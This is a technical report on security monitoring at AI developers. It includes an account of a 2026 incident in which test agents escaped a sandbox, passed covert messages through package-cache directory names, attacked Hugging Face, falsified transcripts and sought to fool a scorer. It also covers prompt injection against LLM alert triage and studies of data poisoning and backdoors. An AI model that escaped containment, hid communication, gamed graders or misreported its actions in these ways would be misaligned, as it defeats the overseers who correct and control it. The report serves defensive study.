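Simple rules found the most attacks but were the least usable, because no team can examine 4,640 false alarms a day. Results also got worse as the company grew. With ten times the people and traffic, one combined method found 32% of attacks within the limit of ten false alarms, down from 62%. Detection cost less than $0.0003 per million events, so computing power was not the obstacle.

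The methods were particularly weak at detecting the copying of large amounts of data, which matters for weight theft. When the copying appeared in only one log, every method that kept false alarms within the limit missed it. Canale then added a baseline for how much each account normally reads from each table at each hour, which found 29 of 39 cases without extra false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups. The result probably overstates the improvement somewhat, since Canale designed the hourly baseline after seeing the missed cases.

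The tuned rules' detection rate fell from 85% to 22% on attack types written after the tuning, and the combined method's fell from 97% to 30%. Canale's simulation also has unusually complete records. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source and lacked identity tables, the methods found the test attackers only once within the limit.

Alert rules are easier to write for a training cluster than for an office network because training jobs are repetitive. The operator can state exactly which files each node should read and which addresses it should contact. Such rules are much harder to write for research machines, and anomaly detection doesn't solve the problem, because almost every new experiment differs from the last one.

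### Triage by language models

Triage means deciding which alerts deserve a person's attention. A language model can read an alert, search for related events and recommend whether to close it. Canale's models removed about 90% of the false alarms in one set of tests. But they closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected, so analysts would never have seen those attacks.

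Tsegai and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave five kinds of language-model agent 1,247 alerts and access to the SIEM. Every agent missed at least 40.4% of the alerts connected to the attack. The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. When their searches returned no records, four of the five closed at least 88% of the real attack alerts. This would be dangerous in a cluster where nobody has turned on logging for file reads, because a search for stolen checkpoints would also return no records.

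Agents made worse decisions when asked to review their own work. In one setup, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones. The researchers then built AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it independently of the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

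That is a large improvement, but attacks made up 18% of the alerts in this test. AIDA's results imply that it passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. With one real attack alert among 10,000 harmless ones, the same rate would give analysts nearly 120 false alarms. In addition, almost all the attack alerts in the test came from scans of a website, which are very different from an attack that uses a stolen training credential.

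*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports even better results for GPT-5, which judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly and made no mistakes on the 50 harmless ones. By the 3/n rule, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%. Evidence from real operations is scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveyed 87 studies and classed nine as having production or field evidence, including only two of the 20 on generative AI.

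An attacker can also influence the model, because alerts contain text the attacker wrote, such as a program's path or command line. In Canale's tests, direct instructions like "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked. Plausible excuses, such as a note that a debugger had approval for an urgent repair, worked better. Within eight attempts, an attacker who could see each verdict persuaded the weaker of two Gemini models to close 56% of the cases it had not already closed.

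The safest arrangement in these tests limited what the model could decide. Rare, serious signals and high-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close other alerts only if it reported high confidence. With Gemini 4, this system kept all the attacks the earlier stages had found, 61% of the total, and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The protection is good but incomplete, because in three new simulations the model closed all the alerts for four attacks.

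### Protecting the records

An intruder who understands the pipeline may try to delete the evidence. Append-only storage accepts new records but doesn't let ordinary users change or remove old ones. A log can also include in each entry a hash of the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the new record and H the hash function. Changing record 500 changes every later hash, so a copy of the latest hash on a separate system exposes the alteration. Neither method stops a compromised node from sending false records, and neither protects records still waiting in the node's collector. Short intervals between batches reduce that second gap.

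Prometheus's local storage can lose evidence too. It can delete its oldest data when it reaches a set size, so someone able to create huge numbers of new series could push out earlier data. It also keeps no second copy on another machine, so a disk failure can erase the history.

Missing-data alarms are easy to build for metrics because the operator knows how many samples to expect. A node with eight GPUs and 50 metrics per GPU should send 400 samples every interval, and silence for two intervals is reason to check. But restarting DCGM Exporter can briefly interrupt its readings and resets some of its counters. If a fleet of 1,250 nodes restarts each exporter once a week, there are about 180 harmless gaps a day. The operator can investigate only the gaps that the maintenance schedule doesn't explain. Event logs need a different test because a quiet night may produce no events. Operators commonly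 send a harmless test event at fixed times and raise an alarm if it doesn't reach the SIEM.

Failures in the analysis also need to be visible. In Snowflake's detector, an empty or malformed answer from the model counts as an error instead of a harmless session, and a run can't finish with unresolved work. Reviewers must give a reason for every decision, and their decisions go into an append-only record.

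A secret captured in an append-only central log is hard to delete, and everyone who can search the log can read it. An engineer may put a password on a command line, for example, or an agent may print an API key in a tool's output. Snowflake removes sensitive data before its detector's model reads a session, then scans again and stops processing the session if any remains. It is also safer to remove secrets before storing logs than afterwards, but automatic filters miss some, and strict ones may delete the command an investigator needs. If a secret reaches the log, the operator should replace the password or key immediately, because copies may exist in the short-term store, the archive and the security team's system.

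## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion as the logs showed it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had security monitoring and staff on call, and alerts fired at both. Both have published unusually detailed accounts of what happened to those alerts.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package mirror that OpenAI ran inside its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet through a flaw in this mirror on 8 July. They found login tokens that Hugging Face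 users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these tokens and weaknesses in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its production workers. They also gained administrator rights on part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

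### Five signals at OpenAI

| Date | Signal | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent uses an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team's observation | OpenAI's report describes none |
| 27 June | Port sweep inside the research network | Security monitoring tool | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory stops working late on 4 July, and an alert follows on 5 July | Monitoring systems | Staff find a break-in, rebuild the mirror and resume cyber tests on 7 July |
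| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Unusual identity-related calls by accounts tied to Artifactory | Security monitoring tool | Staff begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Files from an outside storage account | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their investigations |

A port sweep tries to contact many machines to find out which ones respond. The alert of 27 June was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion. Agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory the previous evening. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

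OpenAI doesn't explain this decision. One likely reason is that the job's name seemed to account for the alert, since hacking tests normally involve scanning networks. Snowflake's reviewers faced a similar problem with authorized work that resembled an attack.

On 5 July, responders found an unauthorized user account and plug-ins that let agents run commands on the Artifactory server. They took the server offline, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. This was a sound response to a compromised server, but it didn't address the agents' cooperation. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or its importance, although one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. Agents reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, soon after the tests resumed.

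OpenAI's report lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. Agents triggered the 19 July alert in a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, and staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that they tampered with the sensors.

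Comparing records revealed the link to Hugging Face. When OpenAI reported the credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

### Messages that looked like package traffic

Until early July, OpenAI gave many research jobs the same Artifactory credential. Agents needed it to install packages, but they could also use it to write files. On 12 May one agent left a note in a file asking others for missing data, and by the next day more agents were finding such notes and adding their own. This required no exploit, so monitors had no failed login or new permission to flag. The shared account name also didn't identify which agent had written each note.

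OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs when it rebuilt the mirror, but the agents found another way to communicate. They created directories in Artifactory's cache and put their messages in the names. In a simplified log, an ordinary entry and a message could look like this (only the second directory name is real):

```
2026-07-08T22:58:12Z  create_directory  ok  cache/numpy-2.4.1
2026-07-08T23:01:40Z  create_directory  ok  cache/zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
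```

In the second line, an agent that had decided its task was impossible asks for help. Both lines record the same permitted operation, and a filter that scans file contents would miss the message.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI-testing organisation METR with the AI safety group Redwood Research, drew on a copy of the relevant part of the cache. The copy held about 20 million files and directories. Some 1.2 million of these belonged to the message board, many of them fragments of larger files. On a first inspection, less than 5% of the rest looked like legitimate use of the mirror.

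The message-board entries alone averaged more than one per second over 11 days, so a simple count of new directories per hour would probably have revealed the board. A similar method, counting calls between services, worked well in Canale's tests. OpenAI had already had a warning of this sort when heavy use by agents caused the outage of 4 July, but the outage first appeared as a reliability problem.

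### The weekend alert at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July, and one of the company's servers first returned confidential data to the agents at 04:38 UTC that day. The last action that Hugging Face recovered took place almost 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after its security team had cut off the agents' access.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to language models that triage its security telemetry and to correlating the signals they picked out. The company's technical timeline of 27 July also describes a failure in alerting. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the SIEM and the tools that analyse running programs both produced signals. Anzenna, a security vendor, quotes the timeline as saying that Hugging Face's software combined these into "a coherent attack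 signal". The software then failed to raise the alert's severity, so it never paged the on-call staff. The timeline does not give the hour of the alert, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 58 hours a page would have saved.

Hugging Face also had records of failed attacks. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* notes that the company's defences repeatedly blocked one type of malicious request over several days, and nobody reacted. SIEMs often classify blocked requests as informational. Kaspersky recommends raising their priority automatically when the number jumps. That would have been a suitable way to detect this attacker because, according to Fortune (2026), most of the agents' actions achieved nothing.

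Fortune also quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents sent every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which tests a command without carrying it out. A dry run usually leaves an event in the cloud provider's audit log, and a worker that processes datasets has little reason to send one. Anzenna lists other events that could have triggered a rule regardless of what the agents' messages contained, such as the use of a node's credentials from an outside address or the creation of a pod with special privileges.

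The agents' control traffic was harder to spot. The agents left commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and a program on the hijacked workers checked for new ones every five seconds. Workers normally read datasets from Hugging Face, so the destination alone would not have looked suspicious in a proxy log, though the regular interval between requests might have.

### Missing records, unwatched records and misjudged alerts

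More logging would have helped with only some of these failures.

| Failure | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| No record existed | Some agent activity, lost when containers reset | The agents' preparations on other companies' systems |
| A record existed, but nobody responsible was watching it | The agents' written reasoning, the message board, the observation of 26 May | Requests that the defences blocked |
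| An alert fired, but people or software misjudged it | 27 June, and in part 5 July | The combined alert that paged nobody |

The May observation is a borderline case because one team saw the activity but apparently did not tell the people who handle incidents. The table omits the alert of 19 July and the discovery of the credentials on 20 July because staff acted on both, although by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days.

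Missing records seem to have mattered least at OpenAI. The agents wrote out their plans in their reasoning and OpenAI kept the text, but it had mainly been monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents rather than that of research jobs. The most damaging mistake was the decision of 27 June, when the responders already had most of the relevant facts.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face eventually recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. About 44% of these took place on 11 July, and 4,914 took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

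Hugging Face learned of those early actions from logs outside its own systems. The agents worked from a sandbox they had taken over on another company's cloud. According to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with its own logs from the dataset workers, pods and API. If the agents had erased the sandbox first, Hugging Face could have studied the effects on its own machines but would have known much less about the preparation.

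Some of the evidence was also unreadable at first because the agents had compressed and encrypted much of their data. A plain text search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding. Stopping at the text search would have left most of the stolen credentials in use.

Hugging Face used language models for much of this analysis and estimates that it took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the logs within the company.

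The agents had read an internal database, but noze reports that network flow logs ruled out bulk copying. Small extracts are much harder to rule out this way, and OpenAI's report confirms that the agents obtained limited results from the dataset server's database. Hugging Face's findings are detailed, but noze notes that no independent forensic team has confirmed them.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

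Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

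Hugging Face inferred from the recovered actions that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The agents' reasoning pointed to a different motive. METR found that many agents already knew how to generate the answers but believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Either motive could produce the same downloads in an action log.

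The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The transcripts were also incomplete, because container resets had erased some activity and some messages had passed through other services. METR thinks it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. It had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR caught this model making errors and could not rule out that it had been deceptive.

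About 7% of the transcripts were partly false because agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the steps that set them up remained visible. OpenAI, however, reported that no manipulation it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI was discussing training and METR studied test runs from July. Neither report resolves the difference, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The difference matters because a monitor that relies on transcripts could approve a command that never ran.

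The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the later attack on its systems, so the history of alerts at OpenAI comes from the company's own account.

### Would a page have come a day earlier?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, which examines an agent's written reasoning and actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One described the cache in its reasoning as "a covert mailbox among agents".

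But this claim about what would have happened is untested. OpenAI does not describe a trial in which the monitor reviewed the July runs without hindsight, and it gives no false-positive rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a 1% rate could mean hundreds of false pages.

Paging someone might not have stopped the run either. On 27 June, people looked at much the same behaviour and let it continue. OpenAI now expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a flag is false. This rule may do more than the monitor to prevent a repeat.

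### Changes to monitoring

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service that ran the sandboxes, and it later resumed some training jobs under tighter security, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Both companies have announced changes to their telemetry and alerts.

| Company | Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The same basic monitoring of identities, networks and control planes in all research environments | Missing and unwatched records |
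| OpenAI | More sensors on individual machines | Missing records |
| OpenAI | Detection of intrusions, data theft and unusual volume on approved connections | Unwatched records |
| OpenAI | Tripwires, and automatic tests of whether the alarms work | Unwatched records |
| OpenAI | Chain-of-thought monitoring, eventually for every job in which a model has tools | Unwatched records |
| OpenAI | Pages at any hour for the most severe alerts, with set levels of severity | Misjudged alerts |
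| Hugging Face | A page within minutes for any high-severity signal, on any day of the week | Misjudged alerts |

Tripwires are decoys, such as a fake password, that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, so they should cause few false alarms, even on research clusters.

Hugging Face's new rule helps only if the software rates a signal as severe, and in July the software failed to do that. The company says it has also improved detection, but its disclosure doesn't explain how. OpenAI is preparing a system that would automatically end a test if staff do not respond to a page within a short time.

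## Why altered or poisoned models leave no event

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left thousands of records because they had to reach other people's machines. Altering a model's weights leaves far fewer records, an attacker who poisons its training data may never log in to the developer's systems, and the model runs as usual after either attack.

### Equal shapes, equal work

In a dense model, every token passes through every layer's full set of weights. The inference engine chooses which GPU kernels to run from the model's architecture, the number of tokens and its own schedule. It doesn't consult the values of the weights. Multiplying an m × k matrix of activations by a k × n matrix of weights takes about

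2mkn

operations, because each of the mn results needs k multiplications and about as many additions. For 1,000 tokens and a matrix of 6,144 by 6,144 weights, this comes to about 75 billion operations. The GPU also reads some 75 MB of weights, and if several GPUs share the layer, they exchange intermediate results of a fixed size. None of these amounts changes if somebody replaces the weights with others in the same format.

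Training on poisoned text doesn't change how much data the GPUs exchange, because the gradient has one number for each weight whatever the text teaches the model. The checkpoint also has the same number of bytes.

A tiny layer can show how a model's behaviour changes while the amount of computation stays the same. The layer computes two scores, "refuse" and "comply", and the model acts on the higher one. Its first two inputs describe the request, and the third is 1 if a trigger phrase is present and 0 if not.

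```
              original weights      altered weights
refuse        3   1   0             3   1   0
comply        1   1   0             1   1   9
```

For the request (1, 2), the table shows the scores and the arithmetic.

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Work in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | refuse 5, comply 3 | refuse 5, comply 3 | 6 multiplications, 4 additions |
| Altered | refuse 5, comply 3 | refuse 5, comply 12 | 6 multiplications, 4 additions |

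The original layer already multiplies by its zeros, so changing one of them to 9 adds no work. Without the trigger, the two models also give identical answers. GPU counters, port counters and request traces measure how much work a system does and when, so they show almost no difference between the two models.

### Output length, routing and power

An altered model will use more GPU time if it rambles, or if it complies at length where it used to refuse in one line, because each extra token takes another round of decoding. The gateway's token counts could reveal this if it happened often. But if one request in 100,000 contains the trigger and gets a reply ten times the normal length, the average length rises by 0.009%, which nobody would notice. A backdoor that swaps a safe line of code for an unsafe one need not change the length at all.

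Mixture-of-experts models are another partial exception. In each layer, a small router sends every token to a few of the layer's experts, which are separate blocks of weights. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that all the routed experts in a layer have the same shape, so routing changes only how many tokens each one receives. If the router sends each of 1,000 tokens to four experts, the experts process 4,000 rows in total, however the tokens are divided among them. But the division affects speed and the traffic between GPUs that hold different experts.

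Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that reconstructed users' text from expert choices, so these choices can contain a lot of information. An operator could therefore send the same prompts to the deployed model and a trusted copy, and compare which experts they use. This might reveal a crude alteration, but prompts without the trigger may well produce the same choices in both, and a model poisoned from the start has no clean copy for comparison. Ordinary telemetry doesn't include expert choices, and Olmo-core keeps its counts of them on the GPU so that the main processor doesn't have to wait.

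Some systems reduce computation by removing small weights and running special GPU kernels that skip them. The amount of computation then depends on which weights were removed, so an attacker who replaces the removed weights with nonzero values could slow the model down, but one who edits only the remaining weights would not. Software can also skip activations that are zero, which makes the amount of computation depend on both the weights and the text. A change in speed would then be hard to attribute to either.

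The values of the weights can also directly affect power and speed. The Olmo-core developers discovered this by accident while comparing two communication methods. One seemed faster, but the tests had used different weights, and the advantage disappeared once the weights were comparable. The developers then timed matrix multiplications of identical shape on an NVIDIA B300, including a grouped multiplication that handles several experts at once.

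| Weights | Grouped multiplication | Ordinary multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normal distribution | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Random, uniform distribution | 31.7 ms | 25.8 ms |
| Random signs, one magnitude | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
| One constant value | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

These are medians of five timings from a single run that did not record power or clock speed, so the cause is uncertain. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that random numbers use more power because more bits flip from one clock cycle to the next. A GPU at its power limit may then slow its clock. The Olmo-core report also cites tests on an A100 in which power varied by up to about 40% depending on the values, while the running time varied by only microseconds.

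These differences are large enough to expose a server that has loaded zeros instead of a model. They are much less useful for detecting a backdoored model, because its weights are statistically similar to a clean model's. Suppose an edit changes one weight in a thousand and, generously, cuts the power used in multiplying by those weights by 40%. Total power falls by 0.04%, or about 0.3 W on a GPU that draws 700 W, which is probably less than the variation between prompts.

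### Chips that miscalculate

Faulty chips create a similar blind spot by accident. In silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong result without any hardware indication, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Error-correcting codes don't catch arithmetic errors, because the code is computed from the wrong result and so matches it.

Silent data corruption is not especially rare in large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini team estimated one event every one to two weeks. Meta's figure includes only errors that stopped the job and were traced to their cause.

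The 2025 study was the first to examine how real faulty machines affect language-model training, using nodes that had failed a cloud platform's tests. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU, and found that a local fault can seriously corrupt training. The size of the initial error does not reliably predict the damage. *TrainSDC* explains that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting harm.

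Developers can check for corruption by watching training metrics such as the loss, or by repeating some calculations on another chip, since a healthy chip will give a different answer from a faulty one. Repeating calculations doesn't help against a backdoor, because both chips multiply the altered weights correctly and get the same result.

### Four risks and their records

Four kinds of harmful change leave different records, depending on how much access they require.

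| Risk | Records that exist | What they omit |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Dataset downloads and writes, reads by the data loader | Which documents teach a harmful behaviour |
| A backdoor written into the weights | Write to the checkpoint, job record of any secret training | What the new numbers do |
| An authorized but harmful change to code or rewards | Commit, approval, job record, training curves | What behaviour the change encourages |
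| A goal or capability nobody intended | Normal records of the training job, results of any tests | The goal itself, and abilities nobody tested |

### 250 poisoned documents

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish a document. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study below.

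Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far fewer can be enough. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained dense models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The team varied the amount of clean text in some runs and ran each setup three times, training 72 models in total.

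The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers counted the backdoor as successful if perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, yet that model learned the backdoor about as well as the smallest model, which was trained on far less clean text.

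Training metrics would be unlikely to reveal documents this rare. A poisoned document has about 1,680 tokens on average, and a batch for the largest K2-Horizon model has about 34 million. Even if every token in the document had a loss 10 higher than normal, the average loss of the batch would rise by only

1,680 × 10 / 34,000,000 ≈ 0.0005

The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later training stage that uses much smaller datasets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

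The study doesn't establish 250 as a universal threshold. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the backdoor produced gibberish, which is much easier to teach than a complicated attack. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison changes with both training progress and model size.

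### A backdoor in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that runs shell commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address, which the attacker could rewrite at any time without touching the model again.

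One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target's machine. The researchers gave the agents 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt included the malicious command.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
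|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These results are for poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a commit message about a routine repair. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent were much less effective, reaching only 3.2% with the file-path trigger on the largest model. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out, because a false technical note is more difficult to recognise than a fake conversation.

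Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command. They also scored about the same as clean models on ability tests, with averages of 58.5% and 58.3% for the 4-billion-parameter models after the first stage. A developer who checked only normal performance would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

The attack needed many more poisoned documents than the 250 used in the earlier study. From the researchers' figures, 0.1% of the training text is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. That was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison was slightly less successful, so the result is weak evidence of exactly how the success rate depends on the amount of poison.

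It is unclear whether larger models are generally more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) added posts to public discussions in the training data to make models favour one name over another. After fine-tuning, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The two studies' results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning corrects a general preference but rarely includes a secret trigger, so it leaves the triggered behaviour intact. The studies also used different model sizes and measures of success.

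A backdoored agent can produce an event once the trigger appears. When the agent downloads and runs a script, a sensor on the user's machine could record the network connection and the new processes. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking commands before they run. But the event would occur after deployment, on a machine that may belong to a customer rather than the developer.

### What a signature proves

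An attacker with write access to a checkpoint can alter its weights without poisoning the training data, and can keep the file's name and size the same.

A hash can reveal the change, because altering even one weight produces a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is impractical. The developer can also sign the hash with a private key, which lets anyone with the matching public key check that the private key's holder approved this exact file. How much protection this gives depends on when the model was altered.

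| When somebody alters the model | Does the signature check fail? |
|---|---|
| Before signing, including through poisoned data | No |
| After signing, in storage | Yes, if the server checks the file before loading it |
| After loading, in GPU memory | No, because the check covers only the file |

An attacker who steals the signing key can sign an altered file, and the file will pass the signature check. Legitimate changes, such as conversion to the serving format, also require new signatures, and someone has to link the new file to the original.

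A provenance record makes that connection. It is a signed statement of what went into a file and which job produced it. This shortened example has invented values:

```
{ "output": { "name": "run12/final", "sha256": "7be1..." },
  "inputs": { "code": "commit 3fa9...", "dataset": "sha256 c40d..." },
  "job": "88213",
  "signedBy": "release-key-4" }
```

If investigators found poison in one dataset, they could use the record to look up every model trained on it. But the signature proves only that the holder of release-key-4 made this statement and that nobody has changed it since. If the dataset already contained 250 poisoned documents when the developer computed its hash, it would still match that hash.

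Repeating the training to check the statement would take as much compute as the original run. It would also probably produce a different hash, because small rounding differences between runs grow over many steps.

### A backdoor that no inspection can find

A signature is also little help when the trainer is dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount. The researchers proved that such backdoors can be undetectable in two senses.

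Their first construction works for any classifier and adds a digital-signature check beside it. If part of the input is a valid signature, the check changes the classifier's answer. Nobody without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, and seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help them make new ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption. However, the check adds weights and arithmetic, so someone who examines the model and knows the expected architecture might notice it.

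Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network of the form

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The weights gᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a specially designed distribution that looks random to anyone without the key. Adding the key to x shifts every angle by about half a turn. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which reverses the answer.

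The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on the same kind of problem. The researchers also give a version for another simple network, based on the assumed difficulty of a different problem.

This second result is more troubling for telemetry. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, so the job record, code version and dataset hash are all correct, and only the random numbers are wrong. Even a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the right program would not be enough unless it also covered where those numbers came from. The customer could supply the random numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together, but proving the whole computation would take much more computation than the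 training itself.

The result covers simple classifiers whose first layer stays random. Developers of language models adjust all the layers by gradient descent, so the result does not show that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors. The researchers showed that any network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that further gradient descent leaves it unchanged, which makes their signature-based backdoor durable. They left open whether the better-hidden kind can survive such training. If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model.

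Attackers who can only poison data are more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter training only through the labels of poisoned examples, where the label says whether an input contains the trigger. Suppose a defender has as many labelled examples, S, as the attacker used. The defender can repeat the attacker's training and build a trigger detector:

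d(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B tests whether the backdoor fires on input x. Any rule that the attacker's training can teach a model, the defender's can teach too, with the same guarantee of accuracy. A rule too hard to learn from examples cannot be installed this way at all. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which might be available only after an attack. Kaneko also excludes backdoors written directly into the weights or hidden in the random numbers. Write access to checkpoints and control of the random numbers therefore deserve closer monitoring than their few events might suggest.

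### Authorized changes to rewards

A harmful change may also go through every approval. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an engineer wants a coding model to be more pleasant to use and proposes this change:

```
- reward = tests_passed
+ reward = tests_passed + 0.5 * user_rating
```

Here `tests_passed` is 1 for working code and 0 otherwise, and users give ratings from 0 to 5. Broken code rated 5 now earns 2.5, which is more than the 2 earned by working code rated 2. If users often like confident explanations of broken code, the model will learn to provide them.

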